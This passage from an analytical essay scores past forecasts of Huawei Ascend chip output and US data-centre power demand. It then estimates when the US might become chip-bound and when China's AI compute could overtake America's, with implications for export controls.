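It isn't clear what the 200,000 measured. A week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given the same figure for all of China's advanced chips, including those for smartphones, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). Bloomberg later reported that Huawei had told customers it was ready to sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, on top of about 100,000 for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects. Officials may have picked up a sales figure for one model, but that is a guess.

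The forecast could have been too low because SMIC made more dies than officials expected, Huawei had more foreign parts, or both. If all 200,000 chips were 910Cs, they would have needed 400,000 good dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC alone to make about 1.5 million Ascend dies in 2025. If they were right, the Commerce Department badly underestimated China's own logic production. But analysts disagree by more than a factor of two about SMIC's capacity at the start of 2026, so the size of this error is unknown.

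The error about foreign supply is easier to see. If Kessler's figure of 200,000 covered only chips made entirely from Chinese parts, it was too high, because CXMT was making hardly any HBM in 2025. If it covered every Ascend that Huawei could finish, it was about a quarter of the actual number, mainly because Huawei had millions of HBM stacks from Samsung. Most of this supply was at least partly known, but outsiders didn't know how much of it Huawei still had.

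### Dies and finished units

In September 2025, Bloomberg's sources said Huawei would use up to 1 million dies in 2025 and 1.6 million in 2026, counting its inventory and allowing for yields (Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). They expected the 2026 dies to go into about 600,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, which have two dies each, and 100,000 of a new chip with four. The 1.6 million dies would therefore make about 700,000 accelerators.

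The forecast of 1.6 million dies from Bloomberg's sources was too low by about half, whether counted in dies or finished chips. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends with two dies each, or 3 million dies. The two forecasts appear to be within 7% of each other only if the 1.6 million dies are mistaken for finished chips.

Most of the sources' error came from one product, the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's total but doesn't appear in Bloomberg's figures. It probably uses slower memory than HBM. Epoch AI expects 750,000 units with HBM, close to the 700,000 that the sources described. The sources seem to have had a fairly good idea of how much HBM Huawei could get, but not of what it would build without HBM.

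Specialists also confuse these figures. Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC would produce a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025. They probably meant dies, because they also put Huawei's potential output that year at 1.175 million finished units. McGuire read the figure as dies but wrote that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish only 200,000–300,000 chips in 2025. But the September post gives 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000–300,000 for 2026.

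McGuire's median estimate for 2025 was 400,000 Huawei chips, and he treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption. The higher figure now looks right, but his conclusion still holds because he calculated that even 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power.

### What forecasters expected for 2026

Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right, but they published it in September, when most of the year was over, and Epoch AI's later estimate relies partly on the same data.

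Patel and colleagues were also close on Chinese memory for 2026. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI estimates 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM. But they concluded that Huawei's total output would fall without smuggling, while Epoch AI expects it to nearly double. Leftover or smuggled foreign HBM accounts for about 40% of the difference. The rest comes from the 950PR, which uses slower memory, an option Patel and colleagues had considered and dismissed.

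Some plans for 2026 were too ambitious. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that China aimed to triple its output of AI chips the next year, helped by three new factories for Huawei and a doubling of SMIC's 7 nm capacity (TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025)). Bloomberg's sources called reports of a tripling unrealistic, and so far they look right. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 2.4 times as many as in 2025. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei imply growth of 1.9 times.

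### US power forecasts that were too low

In June 2025, 451 Research forecast that US data centres would need 58 GW from the grid by the end of the year. They reached 64.4 GW. An error of 11% looks small, but most of that supply was already in place when the year began. Growth of 25% means that 2025 started with about 51.5 GW, so the forecast allowed for 6.5 GW of growth and the country added 12.9 GW, twice as much. (This assumes that 451 Research hasn't revised its figure for 2024 since.)

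451 Research has also raised its forecast for 2030, from 117.1 GW in June 2025 to 134 GW in October and 183.2 GW in April 2026, according to S&P Global. The latest figure implies about 24 GW of new grid supply a year. That weakens the case, based partly on the October forecast, for expecting additions to stay at 12–14 GW a year. Chris Taylor, who runs the battery developer GridStor, told S&P Global he would bet on a lower figure than the new estimate, even though he would benefit from the growth.

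EPRI also raised its forecast of the share of US electricity that data centres could use by 2030, from 4.6–9.1% in May 2024 (S&P Global, 2024) to 9–17% in 2026. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase in demand at 60%. That increase alone should not nearly double the shares, so EPRI may also have changed what it counts. Its new estimates include cryptocurrency mining, for example.

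The turbine makers were too cautious as well. In October 2025 Scott Strazik, GE Vernova's chief executive, did not yet see a reason to expand beyond 20 GW of turbines a year, Utility Dive reported. By December the company was planning for 24 GW a year by 2028, according to Energy Central, and by July 2026 it was aiming for 30 GW in 2030. In October Strazik also expected orders and reservations to approach 70 GW by December, but they reached 83 GW. Siemens Energy has also added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines, according to EUCI. GE Vernova's 30 GW is still only a target, and it won't be clear until the end of the decade whether the company can meet it.

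### Duplicate requests and projects nobody builds

Some forecasts of US power demand have been too high, often because they included data centres that developers would never build. Suppose a developer wants to build one 500 MW data centre and applies to three utilities to see which can connect it first. If each utility adds 500 MW to its forecast, the national total rises by 1,500 MW, even though the developer plans to build only 500 MW.

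Utilities often can't tell whether an applicant has also applied elsewhere, so it is hard to know how common duplicate applications are. The best evidence is indirect. Grid Strategies found a 25 GW gap between utilities' and market analysts' forecasts for 2030, and duplicates may explain part of it, along with delays and failed projects.

PJM may be able to shrink its planned emergency purchase by more than 90% now that utilities have cut their forecasts for large customers. The shortfall is small relative to total demand, so lowering the forecast by 6 GW removes nearly all of it while changing the region's peak demand by only a few percent. The smaller purchase therefore doesn't mean that most of the forecast demand was imaginary.

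Developers also abandon projects they had intended to build. In August 2025 EPRI's list of large AI sites included a Stargate project meant to reach 5 GW by 2030, although EPRI noted that its backers might have cancelled it (S&P Global). EPRI now tries to allow for such failures by weighting projects according to their stage. Its low scenario includes most sites under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning (EPRI, 2026). Its medium scenario includes all sites under construction, 75% of those in advanced planning and 10% of those in early planning. Data centres use 9% of US electricity in 2030 in the low scenario and 13% in the medium one, a difference of more than 20 GW in average demand.

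Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that finished data centres use about half of their grid connection capacity, because operators need room for backup equipment and maintenance. Anyone who treated connection requests as average demand would therefore overstate demand about twofold, even if every project were built.

Smith and colleagues also found that an earlier report from their own laboratory, Lawrence Berkeley, had probably overestimated data centre electricity use. They estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of that report's range, mainly because they used lower figures for past GPU shipments and new assumptions about how much power AI servers use when they run trained models. Forecast shipments of accelerators in 2030 have fallen by as much as half, while forecast revenue has risen. This is because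 manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful units, so counting packages can be misleading in the United States as well as in China.

### The scores

The ratio in the table is the later figure divided by the forecast, so a number above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Later figure | Ratio | What the later figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | At most 200,000 Ascends in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.0 | Estimate |
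| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 Ascends in 2025 | 800,000 | 1.0 | Estimate, partly from the same data |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 400,000 Ascends in 2025 | 800,000 | 2.0 | Estimate |
| Bloomberg's sources, September 2025 | 700,000 Ascends in 2026 | 1.5 million | 2.1 | Estimate for an unfinished year |
| Bloomberg's sources, September 2025 | Up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026 | 3 million | 1.9 | Estimate for an unfinished year |
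| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM in 2026 | 240,000 | 0.8–1.0 | Estimate for an unfinished year |
| Financial Times' sources, August 2025 | China's AI chip output triples in 2026 | 2.4 times | 0.8 | Forecast from April 2026 |
| 451 Research, June 2025 | 58 GW of US grid supply at the end of 2025 | 64.4 GW | 1.1 | Estimate by the same firm |
| 451 Research, June 2025 | 117.1 GW of US grid supply in 2030 | 183.2 GW | 1.6 | Newer forecast |
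| EPRI, May 2024 | US data centre demand in 2030 | 60% higher | 1.6 | Newer forecast |
| GE Vernova, October 2025 | Nearly 70 GW under contract by December 2025 | 83 GW | 1.2 | The company's own count |
| GE Vernova, October 2025 | No case yet for making more than 20 GW a year | 30 GW in 2030 | 1.5 | Newer plan |
| Utilities, 2025 | 90 GW of US growth by 2030 | 65 GW | 0.7 | Rival forecast |
| PJM, 2026 | 6,800 MW of emergency supply | As little as 630 MW | 0.1 | Newer estimate |

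Only GE Vernova's 83 GW comes from a company's own records. All the Chinese figures, and 451 Research's figure for the end of 2025, are estimates or forecasts compared with other estimates or forecasts. The ratios for 2030 show how much the forecasts have changed, and will measure error only if the newer forecasts turn out to be right.

### Why the errors differ

Power for US data centres is fairly easy to observe. A large data centre needs a grid application and often an air permit, its buildings show up on satellite images, and turbine makers tell investors how much they have sold. Three estimates of how much electricity US data centres used in 2024 are within about 5% of each other: 183 TWh, 192 TWh (Smith and colleagues), and an average of 21–22 GW, or 184–193 TWh (EPRI, 2026). Similar methods probably explain some of the agreement. Forecasters mostly go wrong in guessing which projects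 developers will finish and when. They can overestimate or underestimate, and they find out when the sites open or fail to open.

American chips are harder to count than power stations because Google, Amazon and Meta rarely disclose how many of their own accelerators they have installed. Smith and colleagues had to assume that all of these accelerators were in the United States, although Google also rents out its chips in places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands.

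In China, parts of the supply chain are deliberately hidden. Huawei got its TSMC dies through another company, sales of smuggled chips go unreported, and Huawei kept its chip plans secret until September 2025. As a result, analysts disagree even about the past. IDC counted 1.65 million accelerators from Chinese companies in 2025, while the growth rate in DIGITIMES's forecast implies only about 0.9 million. DIGITIMES covers only high-end chips for cloud data centres, which may explain much of the difference. Even so, the 812,000 chips that IDC attributes to Huawei would make up about 90% of DIGITIMES's total.

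The people who publish these numbers also have a stake in them. US officials wanted to show that export controls were working, Patel and colleagues were arguing for stricter controls, and Huawei wants customers to believe it can deliver. In the United States, turbine makers and data centre developers gain when investors expect high demand.

### From one year to 2030

The Commerce Department's fourfold error in 2025 is not a reason to multiply today's forecasts of Huawei's output by four, because much of the error came from a stockpile that Huawei has nearly used up. Another error of that size would require a new source of supply, such as much more smuggling or large imports of memory, or another design that avoids HBM. The accuracy of Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2025 is also weak evidence about 2030, because they counted parts that already existed. By 2030, most of Huawei's memory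 will have to come from production lines that CXMT has yet to build or convert.

451 Research raised its forecast for 2030 by 66 GW, mostly because it now expects faster growth. Its June 2025 forecast implied growth of about 15% a year from 2025 to 2030. Correcting only the starting point, from 58 GW to 64.4 GW, would have raised the 2030 forecast by 13 GW, to 130 GW. The rest of the increase comes from assuming growth of about 23% a year, but one year of fast growth is weak evidence that growth will stay that fast for five more.

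Smith and colleagues warn that forecasts of accelerator shipments are especially uncertain beyond the six months to two years that customers' orders cover. Almost all the accelerators that companies will install in 2030 fall outside that period. The supply of large gas turbines is easier to predict, because customers book them years ahead.

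## When the positions could reverse

Three events could count as a reversal. The United States could stop being limited by power as early as 2027, though perhaps only for a year. China could stop being limited by chips in 2028, mainly if its companies build few data centres. China is unlikely to add more computing capacity than the United States before the mid-2030s, and it may never do so.

### Power in the United States

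At the end of 2026, American companies were short of both power and chips, and observers disagreed about which shortage was worse. Yu (2026), in *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers*, described the problem as getting electricity on time rather than having enough of it. Chen (2026), in *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging*, reported construction delays and power and permitting bottlenecks, and said that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment might be deferred. But Shilov (2026), in *Remember his face*, reported that TSMC had no spare wafers to sell in December and that its chief executive, C.C. Wei, blamed a shortage of chipmaking tools.

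In October, TSMC sent specialists to check how quickly US data centres were being built and whether they would have electricity (ServerNews, *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США*, 2026). According to reports in June, developers had started building only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026. If so, most of the others will open in 2027 or later, and Patel's estimate of 20 GW for 2026 may be too high. If TSMC doubts that customers can power their chips, it may build fewer factories, so a power shortage in 2026 could lead to a chip shortage in 2029.

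A reasonable test of a reversal is whether chips, rather than power, limit total US additions for a full calendar year. The latest forecast from 451 Research implies about 24 GW of new grid supply a year, and on-site plants might add 15 GW. Flexible connections could add up to 19 GW more, although the forecast may already include some of them.

| Year | Supply needed for Patel's chip forecast | Supply without flexible connections | Supply with all of them |
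|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 44 GW | 39 GW | 58 GW |
| 2028 | 61 GW | 39 GW | 58 GW |
| 2029 | 79–88 GW | 39 GW | 58 GW |

The earliest defensible year for a reversal is therefore 2027, when 5 GW of flexible connections would be enough. By 2028, even the full 19 GW would fall slightly short. Chips would remain the main limit until 2030 only if the world made far fewer than Patel expects or the United States added power much faster than in the table.

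The United States could also stay power-bound until 2030 if chip production meets Patel's forecast, few data centres get flexible connections, and shortages of electricians and transformers slow everything else. Power would then fall short every year from 2027. Patel, however, expected chips to be the harder problem.

Power could also stop being the limit if demand falls. If companies defer as much investment as Chen suggests they might, some sites will have spare power, but the United States will add less computing capacity.

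### Chips in China

Data centre capacity could replace chips as China's limit even at a low level of chip output. Rystad Energy forecasts that Chinese data centre capacity will nearly double to 60 GW by 2030, which implies additions of about 6 GW a year. Based on Epoch AI's figures, with allowances for other designers and for chips without HBM, Chinese companies might make enough accelerators in 2028 to use 4 GW of IT power, or 5.6 GW including cooling and other losses. Patel forecasts 5–10 GW of IT power for that year, which would require 7–14 GW including those losses.

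The earliest defensible year for China is therefore 2028. This estimate assumes that CXMT's HBM output grows on schedule and that Chinese companies build no faster than Rystad expects. The second assumption is weaker, because a company that expects more chips can build more space for them. Horinger's buildings took about two years to build, and DeepSeek is already planning a site of about 1 GW.

Some financial analysts expect Chinese chipmakers to catch up with demand at home. Zuhair's *China AI chip output is expected to far exceed domestic demand* cites an analysis by Bernstein, an investment research firm. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* cites Morgan Stanley's forecast that China's AI chip market will reach $67 billion in 2030, with Chinese companies supplying 86% of it. Their sales would then be about $58 billion, up from $21 billion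 in 2026, which is growth of 29% a year. At $20,000 each, $58 billion would buy 2.9 million accelerators.

These forecasts measure what Chinese customers will buy, which may be much less than they would use if better chips were available, so China could be nearly self-sufficient and still far behind. *Escape Velocity*, from the research firm Futurum, forecasts worldwide data centre chip sales of $1.21 trillion in 2030. China's $67 billion would be about 6% of that, although Futurum's total probably covers more kinds of chip.

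McGuire expects China's chip shortage to get worse, because its chip output is growing steadily while demand for AI computing grows exponentially. The evidence from 2026 supports him so far. Huawei had orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and Chinese factories could barely keep up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Chips will probably remain China's main constraint through 2030 if demand stays strong, CXMT struggles with taller memory stacks and Washington restricts sales of factory equipment.

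### Calculating the compute crossover

The crossover date depends on s, China's yearly output of computing capacity as a share of America's, and r, China's annual growth factor divided by America's. If China's output quadruples in a year and America's doubles, r is 2.

After one year China's share is s × r, and after t years it is s × rᵗ. The crossover comes when the share reaches 1, so rᵗ = 1/s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

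**t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(r)**

If r is exactly 1, China's share never changes. If r is below 1, the share shrinks. Either way there is no crossover.

Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei and Nvidia can stand in for Chinese and US output. Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, and about 1% in 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. The table shows how long China would take to overtake the US from each starting share, the first full year it would be ahead, and the effect of doubling each share.

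| China's share | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% in 2026 | 7.9 years (2034) | 4.6 years (2031) | 2.9 years (2029) |
| 8% in 2026 | 6.2 years (2033) | 3.6 years (2030) | 2.3 years (2029) |
| 1% in 2028 | 11.4 years (2040) | 6.6 years (2035) | 4.2 years (2033) |
| 2% in 2028 | 9.6 years (2038) | 5.6 years (2034) | 3.6 years (2032) |

Uncertainty about growth matters more than uncertainty about today's output. When r is 2, doubling China's share brings the date forward by exactly one year, and even a fourfold error, like the Commerce Department's in 2025, moves it by only two years. Lowering r to 1.5 adds 3.3 years to the wait if China starts from 4% and 4.7 years if it starts from 1%.

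Huawei and Nvidia are imperfect proxies for China and the United States, because Nvidia sells chips in many countries, Google and Amazon design their own, and China also gets chips from Cambricon, imports and smugglers. Patel gives figures for a rough check in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, where he says that the United States installs 70% of new AI capacity, measured in watts, and China less than 10%. China therefore adds at most 14% as much computing power as the United States if its chips are equally efficient, and at most 6% if they do 40% as much work per watt. Starting from 14% instead of 4% would bring the crossover forward by 1.8 years at r = 2.

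### How fast China could gain

Output with Chinese memory is growing only slightly faster than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei's output with Chinese HBM to halve between 2026 and 2028, which makes r about 1.4. At that rate, the crossover would come in 2042.

Huawei's total output probably won't keep up with Nvidia's before 2028, because its stock of foreign memory is running out. If it makes 1 million H100e with Chinese HBM in 2028 and 0.4 million with slower memory, its share will fall from almost 4% to 1.4%. That makes r about 0.6 for two years. McGuire's high scenario shows a similar fall.

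Growth could pick up after that. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12–18 million H100e in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to grow from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, or about 2.1 times a year. If Nvidia kept up that pace, Huawei's output would be 3–4% of Nvidia's in 2030, and r would be between 1.7 and 2 from 2028. If both companies kept growing at those rates, the crossover would come between 2035 and 2038.

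Patel's forecast of 50 GW for China in 2029, equivalent to about 20 GW of American chips, implies an earlier date. If the United States kept its current share of world additions, it would add 63–70 GW that year, and China would reach about 30% of that. At r = 2, the crossover would come in 2031. That is the earliest defensible year unless the United States has a severe power shortage, although the 50 GW forecast looks much too high.

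A crossover in 2030 would require very fast growth. Starting from 4% in 2026, r would have to average more than 2.2 for four years. Starting from 1% in 2028, r would have to be 10 for two years.

### If power capped American growth

A power shortage would slow, but not stop, growth in American computing. If the United States could never add more than 35 GW of IT load a year, which is 70% of Patel's world forecast for 2027, and new chips did 40% more work per watt each year, US additions of computing would still grow by 40% a year. If Chinese output doubled every year, r would be 1.43, and the crossover would take nine years from a 4% share. Ignoring the improvement in American chips would reduce that estimate to 4.6 years.

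The next improvement could be larger than 40%. Nvidia claims a 5.4-fold gain in computing per megawatt for Rubin, and even half of that would let the same 35 GW provide 2.7 times as much computing.

To match 35 GW of American additions, China would need about 87 GW of its own chips, based on Patel's ratio of 50 GW of Chinese chips to 20 GW of American ones. That is at least nine times the domestic production he expects in 2028. At Horinger's efficiency, 87 GW would take about 84 million Ascend 950s. Making them at a 50% yield would require about 240,000 advanced wafers a month, three times what Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2027. If American chips kept improving by 40% a year and Chinese ones by 20%, China would need about 140 GW by 2029 to match the same 35 GW.

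For China to pull ahead by 2030, the United States would have to build very little. A megawatt of recent Nvidia chips provides 1,000–1,400 H100e. Improving that by 40% a year for four years would raise it to about 3,800–5,400. At that efficiency, the 18 million H100e at the top of Epoch AI's optimistic case would equal only 3–5 GW of American additions. If other Chinese designers and imports doubled China's total, it would still equal less than 10 GW.

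Patel estimates that the United States added roughly 20 GW in 2026. Slow grid connections alone are unlikely to cut that pace by more than half, but laws against new data centres might. In August Patel complained of bans in New York, moratoriums in Texas and an Ohio proposal to make developers pay their neighbours' property taxes. Developers can move to another state, so restrictions would have to be widespread or federal to slow growth that much.

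### Could the two countries swap problems?

A full reversal would leave the United States with spare power but too few chips, and China with spare chips but too little power. The US change is plausible, but the Chinese one is very unlikely by 2030.

If Huawei reaches 12–18 million H100e in 2030 and its chips become 20% more efficient each year, the new chips would need about 17–25 GW at the site boundary, or 150–220 TWh a year. That is at most 2.2% of the electricity China generated in 2024. Local shortages of substations or finished buildings could still leave chips idle in some provinces.

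China would be much closer to a national power limit if it tried to match American additions. The 87 GW of chips in the earlier comparison would draw about 122 GW with cooling and other losses. Running all year, they would use nearly 1,070 TWh, more than a tenth of China's 2024 generation, and China would need to add a similar amount the next year. Power might therefore become China's main constraint before it overtook the United States, unless its chips became much more efficient.

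Chip supply could easily limit both countries at the same time, since factories on both sides are short of chipmaking machines. Patel now expects ASML to make about 100 EUV machines in 2030, roughly twice its recent output.

### Fast and slow progress in AI

The date of a crossover matters partly because of what AI could do before then. In the spring interview, host Dwarkesh Patel summed up the argument as "fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins", and Dylan Patel broadly agreed.

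Patel's argument for an American advantage starts with revenue. If AI revenue keeps growing quickly, American companies can spend it on more chips and power to build and sell better models. Chinese companies have less revenue and infrastructure. In August, Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have more than 5 GW each by the end of 2026. He put the leading Chinese developers at 100–200 MW each, except ByteDance, which has significantly more.

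Patel also thinks American models will become harder to copy. Developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called *distillation*. This works best when they can see the better model's reasoning. As American companies move from selling text to selling finished work, they reveal less of how their models produced it.

If AI earns disappointing returns, American companies will have overbuilt and will probably cut back. Meanwhile, China could finish a supply chain that depends much less on foreign equipment. Patel is confident that China will have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030 and guesses that it might make about 100 a year, while ASML makes hundreds. He expects China to have working EUV machines by then, but not many. He declined to predict a crossover year because an estimate for 2035 is so uncertain.

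A slower race may suit China's plans. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, it would use smuggled chips and stolen technology to keep its models one or two years behind instead of four or five.

Disappointing AI revenue would raise r in the formula by slowing American growth, but the slowdown would have to last for years to matter. If Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, and Huawei reached Epoch AI's optimistic figure in 2030 and then doubled its output every year, the crossover would still not come until 2033 or 2034.

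This is why Epoch AI and McGuire's case against a crossover this decade doesn't depend on fast AI progress. Even an optimistic forecast of Huawei's output in 2030 is far below what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, and its memory suppliers plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on factories by 2030. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's computing power. Blablová and Rahman expected China to be at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade, unless export controls weakened or China solved several technical problems in record time.

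These analyses cover the 2030s in much less detail. They also compare hardware specifications, so they could miss improvements in Chinese software. Epoch AI thinks Chinese AI developers could help Huawei improve its software quickly, because they are short of computing power and willing to share details of their models.

Fast progress might not favour the United States, for two reasons. It could prompt American politicians to restrict AI companies or data centres, while Patel expects China only to speed up. A large lead in computing may also produce a smaller lead in models. Patel says the main training run of Anthropic's Mythos model needed less than 200 MW for about two months. Horinger already has about 170 MW in use, although its chips do less work per watt. American companies use much of their other capacity for research experiments, and Patel says the difference in total computing hasn't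 mattered very much so far.

Patel also doubted that the American advantage required human-level AI. He thought rapid revenue growth might be enough.

### What the timing means for export controls

Export controls lower both numbers in the formula. A ban on finished chips lowers s because China has fewer chips that year, and a ban on factory equipment lowers r because Chinese factories can't expand as fast.

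If Nvidia had sold China 3 million H200s in 2026 and sent fewer chips elsewhere, those chips and Huawei's together would have equalled 19% of Nvidia's remaining output, instead of 4%. China's share would have fallen again the next year unless the sales continued. Equipment takes longer to affect output, but each machine can make chips for many years. At r = 2, halving China's current share delays the crossover by a year, while cutting r to 1.5 delays it by more than three years. Rules on equipment and servicing therefore affect the crossover date more than rules on finished chips do, though the latter matter more for how much computing China has next year.

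If the most important advances in AI come before 2029, restricting finished chips will be more useful than restricting chipmaking equipment. China will probably still be limited by its chip supply, so every imported accelerator would add to the computing it can run. New limits on equipment in 2027 would mostly affect chips that China makes in 2029 and later. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an online essay, argues more generally that chip policy comes too late if AI advances quickly, and that if AI advances slowly, countries will gain more from using AI well than from controlling chip production. After a discussion with readers, the author added that export controls probably would matter.

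If China has enough of its own chips by 2030, a ban on finished chips will affect the quality of the chips it can get more than the quantity. Better chips would still let Chinese companies train models faster and use less electricity, but Chinese data centres wouldn't sit empty without them.

If the race lasts into the mid-2030s, controls may delay China without stopping it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that denying China chips works only for a limited time and pushes China to develop alternatives faster, according to Futurum's essay. Huang has an interest in selling to China, but some evidence supports him. Despite years of restrictions, SMIC and Huawei are together only about five years behind TSMC, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026).

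It is less clear that selling China more chips would slow its progress. McGuire thinks Beijing's refusal to buy weaker Nvidia chips in 2025 was a negotiating tactic, but Beijing has kept supporting its own chip industry whether American rules were looser or tighter.

The controls have already greatly reduced China's share of new computing capacity. Patel estimates that in 2022 the United States added 45–50% of the world's new capacity and China added 30–35%, or 60–78% as much as the United States. By 2026 China was adding at most 14% as much, measured in watts. He attributes some of the change to American investors' greater willingness to fund AI start-ups. A political decision to allow unlimited chip imports could therefore raise China's share much faster than SMIC or CXMT could.

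America's own shortages of chips and power may affect the decision on export controls. When chips are scarce in the United States, every accelerator that Nvidia sells to China is one that an American company could have used. Nvidia has a stronger argument for exporting chips if there isn't enough power to run them all at home. Based on the supply figures for 2028 and 2029, pressure to loosen the controls could grow just as China's factories start producing accelerators by the million.

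### Probabilities and yearly indicators

The percentages below are judgements based on the calculations and the record of past forecasts. No formula produces them.

| Event | Earliest defensible year | Chance by the end of 2030 | Confidence in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, not power, limit US additions for at least one full year from 2027 | 2027 | 65% | Moderate |
| China has more accelerators than it can plug in for a full year | 2028 | 20% | Low |
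| China adds more computing than the United States | 2031, or 2030 if US building nearly stops | 2% | High |
| The US is chip-bound and China power-bound in the same year | 2030 | Less than 2% | Moderate |

There is only about a 35% chance that chips will still be the main US limit in 2030, because the world's chip production may outgrow American power again by then. The compute crossover has perhaps an 18% chance of coming between 2031 and 2035, a 40% chance of coming between 2036 and 2045, and a 40% chance of coming later or never. These longer-term figures are very uncertain because they depend on lithography machines that China has yet to build and on laws that either government could change.

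Several figures that companies or analysts publish each year would shift these estimates.

| Indicator | Sign of a change |
|---|---|
| Rents for old US chips | H100 rents above $2.40 an hour suggest that chips are scarce. Falling rents and rising stocks of unused new chips suggest that power is. |
| New US capacity | Additions well below 35 GW of IT load in 2027 or 49 GW in 2028, with chips in storage, would point to a power shortage. |
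| Flexible grid connections | More than 5 GW of data centres connecting this way in 2027 would make a chip-bound year more likely. |
| ASML's EUV deliveries | Growth well short of 100 machines a year by 2030 would make the US more likely to be chip-bound. |
| CXMT's HBM production | Reaching 55,000 wafers a month before the end of 2027, or 100,000 before the end of 2028, would bring both Chinese dates forward. |
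| Huawei's 960DT and 960PR | Large shipments soon after their launches in 2027 would suggest that memory is less scarce than Epoch AI thinks. |
| Huawei's exports | Large sales abroad, with no waiting list at home, would be good evidence that China is no longer chip-bound. |
| Chinese lithography | Domestic DUV machines in regular use at SMIC or CXMT before 2030 would raise China's growth rate in the 2030s. |

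For the 960 chips, the number that customers have installed six months after launch will be more informative than the launch date.

The most useful figure is China's yearly output as a share of America's. One good year could come from a new stockpile or a large import deal, so two years of growth based on Chinese-made memory would be stronger evidence. If China's share is still 2% in 2028, it will have to double every year (r = 2) for China to overtake the United States in 2034. If the share has already reached 10% by then, the same growth would put China ahead in 2032.
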